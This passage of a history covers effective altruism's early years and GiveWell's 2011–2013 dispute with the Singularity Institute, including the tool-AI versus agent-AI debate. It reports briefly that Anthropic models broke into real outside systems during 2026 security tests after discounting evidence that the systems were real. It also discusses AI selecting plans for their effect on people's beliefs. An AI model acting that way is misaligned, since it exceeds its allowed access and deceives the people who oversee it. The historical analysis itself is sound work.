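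After MacAskill published his history, readers found earlier uses of the term among people interested in AI. Yudkowsky had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007. In January 2003 someone had created a page called EffectiveAltruism on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. That person praised gifts to AIDS charities but argued that work on the Singularity was the most effective altruism available. One commenter doubted that the Oxford group had invented the phrase independently, since Ord and others there read LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied that the idea has only so many possible names and that people often hit on the same phrase by accident. The emails support him, since in them the Oxford group assembled the name from lists of words.

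The Centre's first office was a balcony above a medieval hall in Exeter College, about four metres wide and ten long. The original two projects soon shared it with others, including one that compared animal charities.

### GiveWell finds a large donor

GiveWell had meanwhile become much better at finding and evaluating charities. By 2012 its staff used phone calls and requests for documents to choose a few promising charities, then studied each one closely and visited its work. They also reviewed the evidence for the treatment or service it provided and estimated its cost-effectiveness. Donations that GiveWell could trace to its recommendations rose from about $1.5 million in 2010 to over $5 million in 2011, when it spent only $356,000.

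One limitation of the method became more serious as GiveWell grew. Its staff could not tell a charity in advance how much money a recommendation would bring, so they had to find charities that could use almost any amount. In 2011 they concluded that VillageReach, their top choice, had no immediate need for more money, and they replaced it with the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. They had also decided beforehand which kinds of charity to consider, so they had to ignore promising projects of other kinds.

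In September 2011, Karnofsky's *Announcing GiveWell Labs* described a new project that would consider "any giving opportunity, no matter what form and what sector". It would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had already committed at least $1 million. A few days later, his *Why GiveWell Labs?* gave two reasons for the project. GiveWell wanted to find better uses for money, and to become useful to people who gave more than $1 million a year, who usually wanted to pay for whole projects. GiveWell had far fewer than a hundred $100 donors for every $10,000 donor, so most of the money it influenced already came from the larger gifts.

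Karnofsky admitted that a funder who considers everything will find it harder to apply consistent standards and will know less about each field. But he thought that choosing a field early and sticking to it was "very dangerous", because the choice might matter more than anything the funder did afterwards. He had already changed his own mind about which cause was most promising. He did not mention AI in either announcement, but GiveWell could now study a cause with no proven charities, which its earlier rules would not have allowed.

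Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had met GiveWell early that year. They planned to give away most of their fortune through a new foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna recalled in the foundation's *Teaming Up With GiveWell* that GiveWell's rigour and openness about its mistakes had impressed them at once. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. Over the following year she consulted many other philanthropists and advisers and concluded that GiveWell shared the foundation's values more closely than anyone else. Good Ventures gave $750,000 to GiveWell's top charities in 2011 and $2 million in 2012.

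In June 2012 Karnofsky announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They shared one list of priorities, passed funding requests to each other and sometimes interviewed the same job applicants, but each kept full control of its own money. Karnofsky acknowledged that the arrangement was unusual and might turn out to be a bad idea.

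GiveWell's board discussed the risks later that year. GiveWell promised to publish rules for working with major donors and said it would not become a consultant to Good Ventures or shape its research to suit any donor. It also reported that its search for proven charities was producing diminishing returns, and that most of its research effort was now going into work that was experimental in some way. Its interest in speculative projects and its partnership with Moskovitz and Tuna grew at the same time, and each made the other more practical, because the very rich couple could pay for an untested project alone, which small donors can seldom do.

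### Why GiveWell moved west

By February 2013 GiveWell had moved from New York to San Francisco, where it shared an office with Good Ventures. The first reason it gave for the move was to work more closely with the foundation. GiveWell then had five full-time employees and one part-time employee.

The second reason was that GiveWell hoped to find more donors. Supporters had told the staff that they would meet more of them in California, and GiveWell's *Self-evaluation* of February 2013 gave reasons this might be true. Rich people in New York often sat on several charity boards and had already chosen their causes, but those in Silicon Valley were more likely to be undecided. GiveWell's contacts in technology also knew many other major donors, while its contacts in finance knew few. Silicon Valley's culture might suit GiveWell too, because people there valued openness, innovation and "rational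 altruism".

The staff were not sure about any of this, but they thought moving was a good bet. Their network in San Francisco was already about as strong as the one on the East Coast, although they had always been based in the East. They expected to keep most of their eastern supporters by visiting. They thought a California base could bring them donors they could never have met from New York, and that they would lose little if it didn't.

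None of these reasons involved AI or the rationalists, but the move put Karnofsky and his colleagues near MIRI, CFAR and Leverage just as GiveWell was looking for unfamiliar causes. In June 2013 the organisers of a San Francisco discussion group advertised a talk on the Oxford organisations in a Meetup notice, *Effective Altruism on the Other Side of the Pond, with Holly Morgan*. They divided the movement between "two very specific places" and listed GiveWell, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage as the Bay Area organisations.

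### LessWrong and efficient charity

Many members of these organisations had already met online. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes the movement as a merger, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities that already overlapped. They mixed on the blog LessWrong, among other places. Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute when it sponsored the blog, said he was the person who told LessWrong's readers about GiveWell. He called the match "a marriage made in heaven", because the readers wanted to put numbers on charity and GiveWell had them.

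In late 2010 LessWrong readers held a small contest for the best article on efficient charity. Scott Alexander, a popular writer on the site, entered an essay comparing a donor to an explorer buying supplies for the Arctic on a limited budget. The explorer does not buy the prettiest equipment, because that would leave less money for a warm coat. Alexander argued that donors should be just as strict, since other people's lives depend on what donors buy. A 2011 post titled *GiveWell is aiming to have a new #1 charity by December* described GiveWell as the organisation LessWrong cited most on "optimal philanthropy".

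Readers who agreed on this way of comparing charities could still disagree about whether GiveWell's choices or the Singularity Institute came out best, and they argued about it in LessWrong comment threads.

### A week in one house

Anders had wanted these groups to work together for some time. He once applied to be MIRI's research director, and in about 2012 he suggested to MacAskill that Leverage and Giving What We Can merge. That year people around Leverage started THINK, a network for students, and he hoped CFAR, Leverage and the Oxford organisations would cooperate through it. By his own account this did not work. His next attempt was the Effective Altruism Summit, a week of talks and classes that Leverage hosted at its Bay Area house in the summer of 2013.

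Morgan, who was then running Singer's organisation The Life You Can Save, wrote about it on the organisation's blog nearly every day. On the first day she reported living with 75 other effective altruists, some of whom slept in a second house down the road. Anders later remembered about 60 people, a figure HuffPost also gave in 2015, and Salamon remembered about 50. Morgan's figure is probably the best because she wrote it down at the time, though she may have counted people who stayed for only part of the week.

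Eight organisations introduced themselves on the Sunday. Four of them, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save, 80,000 Hours and THINK, promoted effective giving or careers. Effective Animal Activism worked on animal suffering, and the others were CFAR, MIRI and Leverage. That evening Singer spoke by Skype and advised them to present their ideas in ways newcomers could accept and not to fight among themselves.

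Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the groups present, came on Monday evening and argued that the world needed new technology more than it needed to spread existing technology to more countries. When Morgan asked him why technological progress was good, given that it had led to factory farming, he answered that the shift he wanted would benefit everyone, including poor countries. On Tuesday Karnofsky took questions about GiveWell, and Robert Wiblin spoke about how to choose between causes. Jaan Tallinn also gave a talk by video.

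CFAR taught on three of the seven days. CFAR's *Helping Effective Altruists Be Even More Effective* quotes Anders as saying he invited CFAR because he believed many of its techniques could make a person at least ten per cent more effective, so teaching everyone just one would help the whole movement. Morgan attended eleven sessions and loved them. In one exercise, participants practised approaching strangers at a shopping mall. One participant taught a stranger to play chess, and another persuaded ten people to form a line and massage each other's shoulders. Morgan talked to about ten people and lost $80 to salespeople.

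People also sang, watched the Fourth of July fireworks from a hill and built a fort out of mattresses. They slept very little, and Morgan missed every session on the last day. She left with new friends and felt optimistic that the groups would cooperate, but she also wanted to spend more time preventing personal conflicts within the movement.

Anders and Salamon discussed the week in public in 2021, after their organisations had fallen out. In *Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct. 23 Conversation*, Salamon recalled that the groups had known they should cooperate but had done little about it. She said that after a week in one house they felt part of the same movement, and that "a bunch of people got the AI risk thing" after arriving as sceptics.

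Salamon was there and knew many of the people, but she was recalling events eight years later, gave no names or numbers, and admitted that AI risk had been her main interest. Morgan's diary does not mention anyone changing their mind about AI. The closest it comes is a joke by Yudkowsky, who compared giving to a local pet shelter with "converting the reachable universe into QALYs", which he said was "also cute". Some people may well have been persuaded in conversations that Morgan did not hear. The leading figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism were probably not among them, because Anders recalled inviting them but did not think they had come.

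The week made it normal to count MIRI as part of effective altruism. A few days later Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, published *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), in which he welcomed seeing "all major strands" of the movement in one place. His four areas were poverty, animal suffering, the far future and building the movement. Although Leverage hosted the week, Anders later said that Leverage was friendly to effective altruism rather than an effective altruist organisation.

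### What the founders wrote about existential risk

The founders discussed existential risk from the beginning, as the graveyard meeting shows, and soon wrote about it too. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists usually start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and "often are convinced". Gleiberman (2023), a development researcher who collected thousands of the movement's documents, quotes this remark in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. She argues that the movement used its work on poverty to recruit people for other causes. She cites sixteen documents from 2010 to 2013, by people including MacAskill, Todd and Beckstead, as examples of early interest in AI and existential risk.

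Anyone could have read these documents, because Gleiberman used only material that its authors had put on the open internet, much of it on forums and organisations' own websites. Beckstead finished his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013. That August he, Singer and Matt Wage, another of the seventeen voters, published the article *Preventing Human Extinction*, which the EA Forum lists under Singer's name. Singer was the movement's most famous supporter and its best-known advocate of giving to the poor, and his part in the article shows that the movement was not keeping him away from the subject.

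Newcomers were still much more likely to hear about poverty. In May 2013 the EA Forum carried several short pieces by MacAskill for a general audience, including one on what it means to live on $1.25 a day and another on finding inspiration in cost-effective giving. Reporters also described the movement in terms of poverty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Donor Movement Seeks to Put Data Ahead of Passion* (2013) traced it to Singer's essay on famine, which many members had read at school or college.

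Many insiders saw it the same way. During the 2021 conversation between Anders and Salamon, another early participant wrote in the chat that effective altruism had mainly been about global poverty and high standards of evidence, and had seemed to focus almost entirely on "doing things right now". So the founders' early interest in existential risk does not show that most members shared it. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014*, which announced the next summit to LessWrong readers, described rationality and existential risk as part of the movement "more than ever". This suggests that both had become more prominent.

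GiveWell directed far more money than the Oxford groups did through their forum posts, and its published view was less enthusiastic. In August 2013 Karnofsky explained on its blog how GiveWell's approach differed from that of some other effective altruists. Some people thought it important to first settle questions such as whether enabling a birth is as valuable as preventing a death. GiveWell doubted that further study would get very far with such questions and preferred to investigate ones on which it could make progress. Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first depends heavily on the answer to the question about births and deaths.

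## 2011 to 2013: the dispute over whether the Singularity Institute deserved money

Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. Many of them argued that donating made sense even for someone who did not think highly of the institute, because the whole future was at stake and a tiny chance of success was worth more than anything an ordinary charity could offer. Karnofsky had written in 2010 that AI was a serious subject but that the institute was a poor place to give. Over the next two years he explained why, and the institute's leaders answered him at length.

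### How far to trust a very large estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who multiply several guesses together and then act on the result. Such donors may admit that their estimate is rough, but they take it at face value because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this reasoning led to absurd choices. For example, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives. Charities would also have a reason to keep quiet about their work, since details could only weaken an impressive estimate.

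He compared the problem to online reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, gets a similar result by treating every beer as if it began with ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Statisticians call the starting assumption a prior, and it matters less as evidence accumulates.

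Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the equivalent formula for charity. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance, or spread, of p. Someone estimates that one action is worth X, and errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with variance e. Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine prior expectations with new evidence, gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance, so the best guess at the action's true value is X·p/(p+e).

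If X is 10 and p and e are both 1, the adjusted value is 5. If e is instead 100, so that the typical error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1. A donor should therefore expect about fifty times as much value in the first case as in the second, even though the estimate is 10 in both.

Karnofsky used the formula to answer Pascal's mugging, an argument that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff should govern one's choice. In the usual story, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm people by magic. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying seem worthwhile. Karnofsky assumed that the typical error in such a claim is as large as the claim, which makes e equal to X². If p is 1, the adjusted value is X/(X²+1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger loses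 credibility by exaggerating.

*Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, called this a "very important (and intuitive) result". The result shows that a careful estimate and a wild guess should be treated differently even when they give the same number. The answer to the mugger is less secure, because it depends on errors growing as fast as claims do. If e stayed at 100, a claim of 1,000 would have an adjusted value of about 10, a hundred times that of a claim of 10.

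The choice of prior is also hard to justify. Karnofsky admitted that he did not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody had the figures for any of these. He believed that BeerAdvocate's rankings had changed dramatically after the site weakened its prior. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and said he would probably keep them if the formula turned out to be flawed.

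Carl Shulman, who had argued with Karnofsky about AI since 2007, objected to the bell curve. On a bell curve with a variance of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is less than one in 10²³. Anyone who used this prior would have to treat very large successes as practically impossible, yet some have happened, such as the eradication of smallpox. Shulman wanted a prior with "fat tails", which gives extreme values a realistic probability. He also thought Karnofsky's prior ruled out an immense future population in advance, and he saw no reason to do so, because laws of physics that allow such a population need not be much more complicated than laws that forbid it.

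Karnofsky replied that his general point did not need a bell curve, and that he and Shulman disagreed about the right prior. The formula could not settle that disagreement. A prior with fat tails allows a well-supported claim of enormous value to survive the adjustment, but it can also bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

Shulman pointed out that fat tails also raise the expected value of ordinary charities. If vaccinating children in Africa even slightly improves humanity's chance of surviving, its expected value includes a share of the value of the whole future. He guessed that vaccination might be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at survival, but probably not 10²⁰ times less. Projects against existential risk would also have to compete with one another, so the size of the future was no reason to fund a weak project.

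The institute's leaders mostly declined to defend the argument from tiny probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote that they did not think the probability of a large impact was tiny. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky objected to calling a claim extraordinary because its consequences would be large. He noted that global warming has very large consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

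This is a good answer to anyone who dismissed AI risk as a Pascal's mugging. But Karnofsky thought Muehlhauser had said little about a donor's chance of reducing the risk, which can be minute even when the danger is likely. Suppose AI had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and the institute had one chance in a million of preventing this. Paying for the whole institute would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Whether the institute deserved the money depended on how good its plan was and how well it could carry out that plan.

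### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky discussed the plan with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors, in a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Amodei joined, and in emails until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later published the exchange. Tallinn gave general AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and Karnofsky found this reasonable. But Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful safety work so early, and compared trying to do so to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

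Tallinn answered that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He said he therefore felt like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing was much worse than starting too soon. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one very different from what they imagined, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off.

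Karnofsky suggested a safer kind of AI, modelled on Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. Similarly, a general AI could predict the results of many possible actions, score them by what its user wanted, and report the best one. Tallinn doubted that such a system would stay limited to giving advice. Somebody could write a few lines of code that repeatedly queried the system for its best plan and carried it out. His example was a program that queried the system about what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Rival groups would also be under pressure to let their systems act, because waiting for a person to read the advice wastes time.

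Karnofsky thought people were unlikely to do this if it was unsafe. He worried more that someone would use the system's advice to take over the world, and he did not expect such a person to bother with the institute's research. Tallinn tried to sum up Karnofsky's view as three conditions: the first general AI had to be of the Google Maps kind, it had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a different kind. Tallinn gave this less than a 10 per cent chance because it contained "too many ANDs". Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position, and that specialised AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete first.

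A year later, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) made the idea one of his three main objections to the institute's reasoning. He published the post on LessWrong on 11 May, after Amodei, Cari Tuna, Nick Beckstead and others had commented on a draft. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky wrote just under 14,000.

Karnofsky now distinguished between tool AI and agent AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given their data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, including Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!. The institute's researchers had discussed "oracles", which they imagined as AIs with their own goals that people would confine and question. Karnofsky's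 tool would have no goals of its own, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He complained that the institute had hardly considered such a design, and that by assuming general AI would be an agent, it encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is simple in English but very hard to turn into a program. Google Maps does not compare every possible route, and no computer could compare every possible plan for curing a disease. A program would need a search method, and its answer would depend on that method. He gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A system that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which Google Maps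 does not do.

The advice could also be dangerous. When a chess computer recommends a move, it may be relying on a tree of billions of positions that nobody can follow. If programmers ask for plans that people find convincing, the system may select plans for their effect on what people believe. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that the disease will soon be fatal, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

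Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, so the institute's work would be useful either way. He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

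They also disagreed about whether people could understand what such a system was doing. Yudkowsky mentioned the program that won Netflix's million-dollar contest. It combined 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were very hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had understood it well enough to keep improving it.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator wrote that in ordinary office computing, when a program answered a question reliably, they let it act with as little human input as possible. They called this "a natural progression" and said that only long experience and many errors had taught them to do it safely.

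General AI has developed similarly. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected, but by 2026 companies were selling similar models as agents that often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that the systems were real. Karnofsky was right that general AI could begin as a useful tool, but Tallinn better predicted what people would do with it.

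Karnofsky had also misjudged how programmers would build general AI. He told Tallinn that they would probably have to understand general intelligence before they could program it, and that people had written the best chess algorithms. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, and language models later developed general abilities that nobody had programmed into them. Karnofsky's safe design required separating a system's calculation from its explanation, which the developers of these systems can't easily do.

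### A theory that nobody could test

Karnofsky's first objection in the 2012 post was that an AI designed to be friendly might destroy humanity anyway. He imagined that the institute had finished a design and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a seemingly airtight proof that the AI's goals were good. He put the chance of catastrophe at over 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. The programmers might have chosen bad goals or expressed good ones wrongly. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that caused no trouble until it had already changed a great deal.

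Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer known for his work in cryptography. Dai wrote that cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove their systems secure, but still found that some proofs were wrong or used the wrong definition of security. An AI project might have no second chance to fix such a mistake. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually failed unless people could test and correct them, and he called the institute's plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

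Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was very hard but disputed the 90 per cent. He said a proof was meant to keep an AI's goals stable as it rewrote itself, and that he had never claimed it would guarantee safety. Most of the work lay in choosing what to prove. He argued that human values were complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could already know that a hundred experts would miss something. Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky's objection depended on his other one, about tools. If tools were not much safer, a theory that reduced the danger even a little was still worth having. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches that the institute had not thought of.

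AI companies have since relied on the kind of trial and correction that Karnofsky recommended. They train a model, test it, fix what they can and release it, and none has waited for a proof that it is safe. This supports his view that useful safety research would depend on experiments. But the institute worried about an AI too powerful for anyone to correct after a mistake, and experience with weaker systems does not show how to avoid that.

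Karnofsky's remaining objection to the institute's reasoning was that its work would matter only in a very specific future. That future seemed to require a sudden jump from the software of 2012 to a machine that outdid people at everything. If AI instead improved in one field after another, people would reach general AI with much better tools for thinking about it, and might have no use for theories from 2012. Programmers also tended to call software intelligent only when it did what they wanted, so friendliness might come as part of any successful design. He put the chance at over 90 per cent that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, or close to it. His objection was much like Tallinn's complaint about "too many ANDs", but directed at the institute.

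Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence. He argued that machines would eventually do most work, because people can easily copy and improve them. The machines would not necessarily do what people liked, but research could make it more likely that they would. The change might still come quickly. If computers were already powerful enough when someone found the right software, one AI could become ten billion as fast as people could copy it.

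So far AI has improved over many years and across many fields, as Karnofsky expected. But whole research teams at the leading AI companies now work on the distinction he thought would probably become irrelevant, because a model can understand what people want and still do something else. He also had other doubts, such as whether general AI would come soon or would attack people when it could bargain with them, but he wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been his only objections.

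### The people asking for the money

The institute had no past results of the kind GiveWell usually studied, so Karnofsky had to judge its people instead. He liked many of them and admired how much they cared about being right, but he had several reasons to doubt the organisation.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters mentioned Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky knew of no public statement by either man accepting the institute's specific arguments, and their talks at the Summit suggested that they did not accept them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation of every kind, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions for safety. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, but he pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work. Tallinn had also quoted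 Moshe Looks, who led research on general AI at Google, as telling developers that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky.

These people knew the field, but they were too few to amount to the broad agreement that Karnofsky said might change his mind. Many more scientists began to express concern from 2014, which weakened this objection to the cause. Their concern did less to answer his doubts about the institute, since a scientist could fear AI without trusting the institute to deal with it.

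Karnofsky also thought that the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they reasoned better than other people. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he wrote that writing good essays about rationality no more proved that someone was rational than writing good essays about basketball would prove that they could play. He wanted to see achievements such as successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. Muehlhauser answered that, according to psychologists' research, rationality only weakly predicted success. Karnofsky thought it predicted success strongly among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters.

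Tallinn had objected to this kind of test in 2011, saying that asking the institute for commercial products was like insisting that the cure for a fatal disease also be useful for something else. Karnofsky worried that without such a test the staff had no way to discover that they were wrong. If outsiders rejected their arguments, the staff could blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of revising the arguments.

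He also found that the institute did little of the research it said was urgent. The staff seemed to spend much of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular writing. Muehlhauser explained that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a community before it could find either.

The 2009 theft troubled Karnofsky too. The institute had lost the equivalent of 22 per cent of that year's budget, which he considered a major failure of hiring or financial controls. A commenter who had taken part in the decision to report the theft said the board had expected the report to put donors off. The board went ahead partly because it did not want secrets that others could expose, and partly because embezzlers often steal from several charities before one of them reports it. The reader who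 examined the institute's tax returns for *SIAI* had also found errors in the accounts, including an opening balance for 2006 that was $70,179 too low. Later returns included that money, so it was not missing.

The institute's leaders were unusually frank about these failings. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser recalled that when he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky said that the recent improvements would have been impossible without more money than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, because several had cost very little. One reader wrote, "I just fell in love with SI," and was astonished that they could say such things on the internet.

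Karnofsky still advised people not to donate to the institute, though he considered existential risk a promising cause and GiveWell Labs intended to study it. He suggested that donors who cared about it could put their money in a dedicated fund until better projects appeared, which would also give the institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser replied that improvements cost money and that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standards, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors waited. This was a fair question, because waiting made sense only if something better was likely to appear in time.

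### What the institute changed

Some of the reforms had begun before Karnofsky's post. Amy Willey, who joined in December 2009, was largely responsible for the earlier ones. The institute consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. The pace of reform increased after Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, the new director of development, arrived in September 2011. The institute issued a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. After the post, Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers so that an outside accountant could eventually audit the accounts.

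Muehlhauser had read the post in draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. His criticism therefore did not start the reforms, though it pushed the institute's leaders to explain them in public.

The institute also narrowed its work. CFAR took over the rationality training. Timelines connects the sale of the Summit and the name change to MIRI with a decision to concentrate on AI research. This research was mostly mathematics, done partly through workshops for outside researchers.

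Karnofsky kept following the institute's progress, and in October 2013 he asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about their plans. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records their answers. Yudkowsky wanted to describe a set of open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook. Muehlhauser and two colleagues were organising the workshops and testing ways to reach technical people. Paul Christiano, a young theoretical computer scientist, was developing an idea from a November 2012 workshop about how a mathematical system could assign probabilities to statements about itself. The institute hoped this kind of work would help explain how an AI could safely rewrite its own program.

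By then the institute had dealt with many of Karnofsky's complaints about its management and was doing more of the research he had found missing. But it had also become more committed to developing a theory of safe AI long before anyone could test one. Karnofsky had written in 2012 that such a theory would most likely be irrelevant, though he later changed his mind about funding AI safety.

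## 2012 to 2016: shared houses, workshops and overlapping jobs

After the Singularity Institute handed its rationality training to CFAR, newcomers could join the community by paying for a four-day course. Some later moved to the Bay Area, where they often rented houses together and found work at one another's organisations. By 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was deciding which AI safety work Open Philanthropy should fund, lived with a researcher who advised him on it.

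### How CFAR began

Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The institute ran a trial camp from 28 May to 4 June that year, followed by the longer Rationality Bootcamp. Salamon advertised the trial camp as a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". She left existential risk out of the name when she announced three more camps for the summer of 2012, calling them "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness".

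The organisers registered a separate nonprofit in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation, and announced its new name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in May 2012. Its founders were Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch, according to an archived Wikipedia entry, *Center for Applied Rationality*. Critch recalled in *Rationality as a social movement* that the institute had invited him to teach at a 2011 workshop on "rationality and social effectiveness". In spring 2012 he helped run a well-attended weekly seminar in Berkeley's mathematics department on applying mathematical thinking to everyday goals. CFAR helped start SPARC, a free summer camp for high-school students, in August 2012.

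The first workshops were improvised. In *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, one of Salamon's colleagues recalled doubting that they could be ready in six weeks but deferring to Salamon's greater experience. People at the May 2012 camp ended up sleeping in a heap on the living-room floor.

CFAR soon became more professional. It ran seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, and by July 2017 it had 909 alumni. A three-day workshop in Ossining, New York, in November 2013 had 23 participants, according to The Wall Street Journal's *More Rational Resolutions*. Others lasted four days or slightly longer. A place usually cost about $3,900, including food and lodging. CFAR offered some financial help, and in October 2014 it tried a cheaper day-and-a-half course.

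### Four days of exercises

*The Happiness Code* (Kahn, 2016), an article in The New York Times Magazine, described an intensive four-day workshop of lectures, exercises and group discussion. The instructors drew on behavioural economics, which studies the systematic mistakes people make when they choose. They wanted participants to notice such mistakes in their own lives and practise ways to avoid them.

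One exercise, "goal factoring", starts with something a person does or plans to do, such as going to the gym every day. The person writes down every goal the activity serves, which might include better health, looking good and getting away from work. They then look for other ways to reach each goal. Someone who mostly wants a break from work might do better with a walk, and someone who wants company could join a football team. Next, the person makes a new plan and imagines carrying it out. If they still feel reluctant, they have probably missed a goal or a cost, and they go back to the list.

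By 2016 CFAR was teaching "double crux", a way for two people to work through a disagreement. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the disagreement if it turned out to be false. Suppose one person wants to fund AI safety research now because they expect general AI within twenty years, and the other doesn't because they expect it in a century. If each would change their mind about funding on learning that the other was right about timing, they share a crux, and they can compare their evidence about timing instead of arguing about funding. If they get stuck there too, they look for the crux of that disagreement.

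The method works best when an opinion depends on one main belief, but many opinions depend on several. For example, Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute in 2012 combined doubts about its theory, staff and finances, and he could have dropped any one of these doubts without changing his advice to donors.

Participants also spent a lot of time talking. *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*, written by someone who attended in 2013, describes late-night conversations so enjoyable and valuable that people kept missing sleep. By the last day, both participants and instructors were worn out. The account suggests offering everyone modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and strongly recommends the workshop.

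To measure the workshops' effects, CFAR surveyed people who had attended between February 2014 and April 2015. The study, published in 2015, found that on average they were somewhat more satisfied with their lives and emotionally steadier afterwards. It relied on participants' own answers and had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it could not show that the workshop had caused the change. It also provided little evidence about whether people reasoned better, which was what CFAR had set out to teach.

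For its 2017 Impact Report, CFAR examined which participants had increased the good they could expect to do. Of those who had, 29 per cent had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 per cent of the others. LessWrong's entry on the Bay Area quotes this difference, which was one of the clearest CFAR found. It may reflect how CFAR thought about impact more than what it taught. For example, someone who took a job at MIRI would probably have to move and would also count as having more impact. Even among participants who had increased their expected impact, most had not moved because of CFAR.

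### Teaching reasoning and recruiting for AI safety

CFAR's connection with AI was public. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, a three-week course for potential researchers. Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management but understood that the programme had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI", according to a grant page quoted by Timelines Wiki. Also in July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 to CFAR for a workshop for 45 promising AI students, or about $2,500 per student.

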